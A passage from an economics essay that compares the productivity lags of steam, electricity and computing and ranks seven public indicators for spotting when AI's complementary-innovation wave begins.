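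Nobody measures those hours, but the Census Bureau could. It already surveys the same businesses every 12 weeks, and its extra questions cover AI in 15 business functions. It could also ask how many staff hours went into redesigning work, training people and preparing data for AI. If the answer were close to zero, the weak productivity figures could be taken at face value. If the hours were large and rising, official figures would understate growth, but the projects could still fail, as many hospitals' electronic records projects did. The bureau would then have to follow the same firms for several more years to see whether those that had spent the most hours outperformed the rest.

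## What the cases share, and which AI signs to watch

Warning signs appeared before the complementary waves of steam, electricity and computing, but how early they appeared depended on what an observer measured. The table dates steam's wave to 1850–70, when steam's contribution to British growth peaked, electricity's to 1919 and computing's to 1995. Atlantic shipping is dated separately, and the last three rows are false alarms.

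| Sign | Date visible | Date of wave | Lead time (years) | Could contemporaries have read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam: published fuel economy of Cornish engines | 1811 | 1850–70 | about 40–60 | Yes, but many engineers disbelieved it |
| Steam: coal use of marine compound engines | about 1853 | 1860s, on the Atlantic | about 10–15 | Yes, shipowners could work out the routes |
| Electricity: electrical share of patents | 1890 | 1919 | about 30 | Yes, by hand count |
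| Electricity: lathes adapted for individual motors | 1904 | 1919 | 15 | Yes, from toolmakers |
| Electricity: crossover patents | 1911 | 1919 | 8 | Only by reading every patent |
| Electricity: number of factory motors | 1914 | 1919 | 5 | Roughly, from census returns |
| Computing: quality-adjusted prices | 1967 | 1995 | 28 | Specialists only |
| Computing: large sites adding servers | 1989 | 1995 | 6 | Yes, from a commercial survey |
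| Computing: faster fall in chip prices | 1994 | 1995 | 1 | Chip buyers only |
| Nuclear power: low promised prices | 1960s | none | – | Yes |
| Biotechnology: share-price boom | early 1980s | none | – | Yes |
| Nanotechnology: patents that many fields cited | 2007 | none so far | – | Yes |

Measures of the technology itself, such as an engine's efficiency or a computer's price, mostly changed decades before the complementary innovations appeared. They showed that something important was possible, but not when it would happen. Measures of what users and their suppliers had done changed 5 to 15 years before the innovations. Coal use at sea was unusual because shipowners could use it to calculate which routes would be profitable.

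Part of this difference is built in, since a count of users' purchases cannot rise until adoption is under way. Such counts are still useful, because adoption came years before productivity gains in both American cases. But nobody has made similar counts for technologies that disappointed, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Dating two eras by the same rule

The length of every lag depends on the starting date, and inventions make poor starting dates. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879 and his New York power station from 1882, and a mainframe predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. Jovanovic and Rousseau instead start an era when the technology reaches 1 per cent adoption in the median sector, and end it when adoption levels off.

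When 15 manufacturing industries are ranked by the electric share of their horsepower, the eighth reached 1 per cent in about 1894. For computing, the corresponding date is 1971, based on the share of computers and software in the capital of 62 industries. Measured this way, the lag was 25 years for electricity (1894 to 1919) and 24 years for computing (1971 to 1995).

Two cases are too few to establish a 25-year rule, and they use different measures, one of factory power and the other of capital across the economy. Steam also fits the pattern badly. According to Crafts, mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of Britain's steam power in 1870, while agriculture and most services used hardly any. The median sector of the whole economy may therefore have been below 1 per cent when steam contributed most to growth.

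The matching lags are also evidence against using the speed of a price fall to predict timing. Electricity became about 10 times cheaper relative to consumer prices over the twentieth century. Computer prices fell far more, yet computing's wave came no sooner. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that a rapid fall may even delay adoption, because a buyer who expects a much cheaper machine next year has a reason to wait. Firms could delay adopting AI for the same reason.

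Patents per head surged between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977, and trademarks rose in the same periods. New stock-market listings, as a share of total market value, surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. These surges began 18 to 24 years before the productivity gains, but their dates come from charts that cover more than a century. Patenting also picked up after the Civil War and the Second World War, so an observer in 1980 could not have known that the new rise was different. Changes in patent law might explain some of the rise in patents, but trademarks, which patent law does not govern, rose even more steeply.

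If new firms bring a technology to market, industries with more new listings should adopt it more fully. Jovanovic and Rousseau tested this by comparing each manufacturing industry's new listings in 1890–1930, as a share of its stock-market value, with how far it had electrified by 1929. They estimated that an industry with 90 per cent electric power had a listing share only about 4 percentage points higher than one with 50 per cent. The relationship explained 3 per cent of the variation between industries. A similar test for computing explained 1 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant. A surge in listings may show that investors expect change, but it does little to identify which industries will change.

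### How much each technology added to growth

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) puts the three technologies into one growth-accounting framework. The title refers to economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
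| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1991–95 | 0.79 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Even the revised peak for steam, 0.38 points in 1850–70, is well below computing's contribution in the years when Solow could not see it in the productivity statistics. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computing so soon.

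Even a fast-growing technology adds little to economic growth while it earns a small share of national income. In 1974–90 the stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8 per cent a year but earned only 1 per cent of income, so it added 0.29 percentage points to annual growth.

For electricity in the 1920s, Crafts used an estimate, based on David and Wright's comparison of industries, that putting a motor on each machine raised manufacturing's total factor productivity growth by 2.4 points a year. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the economy, so this added about 0.7 points to national growth. Without it, electricity would have contributed about 0.3 points. Reorganised factories therefore account for most of electricity's contribution.

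Crafts had no such estimate for computing. Total factor productivity growth outside the computer and chip industries rose from 0.51 points a year in 1974–95 to 1.13 in 1996–2000, but nobody had measured how much of the rise computers caused.

The figures are not fully comparable. Statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality but had no similar adjustment for steam engines or motors. Removing the computer adjustment would lower computing's contribution before 1995 by a little under 0.2 points, bringing it close to electricity's. Crafts also probably overstated electricity's contribution before the 1920s by using capital shares from 1925.

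For AI, this means that spending on chips and data centres can add noticeably to growth before any complementary wave begins.

### Who invented, how openly, and on what network

Different groups adapted each technology to new uses. Cornish mine engineers improved the steam engines their employers used. Toolmakers, utilities and inventors trained in other technical fields did much of the work for electricity. In business computing, firms' own computing departments and software sellers did the work. AI companies and software firms have done most of the visible work of adapting AI so far, although customers have begun to add their own data and procedures.

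The cases also differed in openness. The Cornish engineers Nuvolari studied shared designs and seldom patented them, while electrical inventors patented heavily. Some AI models are closed and others are open-weight, and WIPO says the open ones let many more companies, researchers and individual developers build on advanced AI. Patent counts will miss much of that work.

Some technologies needed a network before they were useful. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, contrast railway track and electricity distribution, which investors had to pay for in advance, with computers, which firms could buy a few at a time. AI resembles computing for customers, who already have internet connections, but is closer to electricity for suppliers, because data centres first need large investments and grid connections.

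Cave and colleagues warn against using past sequences to predict what comes next. Computing, for example, alternated between general-purpose and specialised machines. They also describe the danger of excess volatility, where new versions of the core technology replace one another too quickly for other industries to build on any of them. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, so a firm that fits its work closely to one model may soon have to adapt it again. Standard connectors reduce this risk.

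### Each technology spreads in its own way

Agrawal and colleagues argue that economists have concentrated on the costs of co-invention, which all general-purpose technologies share, and neglected the benefits, which differ between technologies. Their first example is the internet. In a survey of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000, those in large cities were more likely to have advanced systems for internal operations, as expected if skilled help is easier to find there. But establishments in smaller places were more likely to use email and the web, because cheap communication is worth more to an isolated firm. Looking only at the places with the most skills would have missed this second pattern.

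Agrawal and colleagues describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, and their medical example shows how a better prediction can make people less willing to use it. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model on 246,265 emergency visits, and it predicted heart attacks better than doctors did. A hospital can respond to a suspected heart attack with a stress test, which costs about $4,000, or with catheterisation, an invasive procedure that costs about $28,000 and allows immediate treatment. In Agrawal and colleagues' illustrative figures, doctors and managers agree on a stress test when the chance of a heart attack is 15 per cent. If a better model puts the chance at 50 per cent, managers prefer to go straight to catheterisation, but doctors still prefer the stress test. Managers who foresee this dispute may decline to use the model.

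Electrification required firms to move machines. If Agrawal and colleagues are right, much of AI's co-invention will consist of deciding who makes which decisions, which is harder to count than motors. Their argument concerns models that advise people. Firms may need agreement from fewer people to use agents that carry out whole tasks, but they still have to decide what an agent may do without approval.

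### Whether AI will move faster

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, because computing did so faster than steam. Whether these lags have been getting shorter depends on the starting dates. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. Computing's lag was 24 years if counted from the first microprocessor, which continues the trend. Baily and colleagues count from the late 1940s, when the transistor appeared and computing costs began their steady decline, and get about 50 years, which is longer than electricity's lag.

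A better reason to expect complements to arrive quickly is that AI, unlike the steam engine, can help develop them. Software stayed expensive as other parts of business computing became cheaper, because people had to write it. AI programming tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code can now edit, test and correct programs with little supervision, which lowers the cost of fitting AI to a firm's work.

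*AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, from the University of Sussex, summarises Crafts's *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021) as attributing past lags to gradual technical improvement, gradual falls in the quality-adjusted price of equipment, and the time firms need to reorganise. AI is improving and getting cheaper quickly, so the main uncertainty is how long firms will take to reorganise.

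Suppose a firm needs five years of software and design work to adapt, then another five to agree on new responsibilities, train staff and satisfy regulators. If AI cuts the time for software and design by 90 per cent, the total falls from ten years to 5.5. Even if that work took no time at all, the firm would still need five years.

Early use was also concentrated in some occupations. Baily and colleagues report a 2025 Anthropic study of millions of conversations with its Claude models. Occupations that made up 87.6 per cent of American employment accounted for no more than their proportionate share of use, while computing occupations were far above theirs. The case for a shorter lag is therefore strongest for industries whose work is mostly software. It would be stronger elsewhere if AI learned to do most human work. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) suggests that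 the closest comparisons would then be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and lags measured on motors and computers would be a poor guide.

### Seven signs, ranked by their record

Testing any early sign requires a separate way to date the wave of complementary innovations. The late 1990s and the 1920s suggest a standard: total factor productivity growth outside the industries that make AI should rise by at least half a percentage point a year, for three years or more, and in most industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the annual figures.

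No past case supplies exact cut-offs for AI, so the numbers below are judgements based on the readings of late 2026.

| Sign | Public series and updates | Reading that suggests a wave | Reading that counts against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use by ordinary firms | Census Bureau business survey, every two weeks; questions on business functions, occasionally | Retail's share doubles from about 14% within three years, and firms use AI in more functions | Retail stays below 20% while the information sector passes 60% |
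| 2. Cost of a finished job | Epoch AI's prices for a fixed ability, irregularly | Cost including checking falls below the old cost in several jobs outside software | Tokens get cheaper but finished jobs do not |
| 3. Components for particular industries | Public connector directories and download counts, continuously | Products for particular trades multiply, and firms pay for them | Growth stays in programming and office tools |
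| 4. Computing capacity | International Energy Agency estimates of data-centre electricity use, about yearly | Use grows by about 16% a year or more, and rents for older chips fall | Projects slip and those rents keep rising |
| 5. Crossover patents | Patent-office records, weekly; WIPO counts, irregularly | The share of non-computing patents that cite AI doubles from about 10%, across most fields | Growth comes from software or a few large owners |
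| 6. AI skills in job postings | Published summaries of Lightcast data, irregularly | The share outside the information sector doubles from about 6% | That share stays flat while the information sector's rises |
| 7. New listings | Stock exchanges, daily | Firms that apply AI in several industries go public | Nearly all the value is in AI models, chips and data centres |

Use by ordinary firms is the first sign to watch because counts of motors and servers rose five or six years before two different waves. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the gap between leading and lagging industries was widest around 1919, just as the surge began, so a wide gap today is not evidence against a wave. The easiest mistake is to treat any use as deep use. The Census figure for early November 2026, 25 per cent of firms, is not comparable to electricity's 25 per cent share of factory power in 1909, because the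 Census counts any firm that used AI at all in the previous two weeks.

Cheaper inputs preceded all three waves. Cost is a weaker sign than use because only shipowners, who knew their break-even point, could use it to predict timing. No public series tracks the full cost of finished AI work, so an observer has to combine token prices with firms' records of checking time and failures. The most likely false signal is a price set below cost, as happened with nuclear power.

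AI components for particular industries have precedents in the lathes of 1904 and in packaged business software, which half of large computer sites relied on by 1989. Automated downloads are the most likely reason that download counts would mislead, so a count of paying customers in each industry would be much better evidence.

Utilities' generating capacity passed that of all industrial users about five years before the factory surge. Steam is weaker evidence, because Barcelona's harbour came two decades after the marine compound engine. Growth in data centres could be a misleading sign if AI companies use most of the new capacity to train models, or if they build more than customers want.

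Crossover patents gave eight years' warning for electricity, but that is one case, and nanotechnology's widely cited patents were a false alarm. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports figures from an OECD study, *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?* (2025), which counted 32,780 generative AI patents in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance for 2000–2023. A falling ratio of software patents to those in other fields would be a good sign of complementary innovation. The main risk is that the count only confirms a wave that has already started, because applications are published after a delay and, according to The Jerusalem Post, generative AI patents no longer run years ahead of the market.

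The evidence for job postings as an early sign is indirect. Places with more engineers and scientists produced more electrical crossover inventions. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's data, the pay advantage of skilled workers was high early in electrification and rose again after 1978, but they combined several wage series, so the pattern is only suggestive. Employers can also add "AI" to an advertisement without changing the job.

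New listings rank last, although they surged before both American waves, because they failed the industry-level test and investors also rushed into biotechnology. Household use is not on the list. Nearly 70 per cent of American homes had electricity by 1929, but they were being connected both before and during the factory surge. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, cites OECD figures showing that 36.8 per cent of people in member countries used generative AI in 2025, including more than three-quarters of students. That is fast adoption, but students can use a chatbot for homework without any firm having to reorganise.
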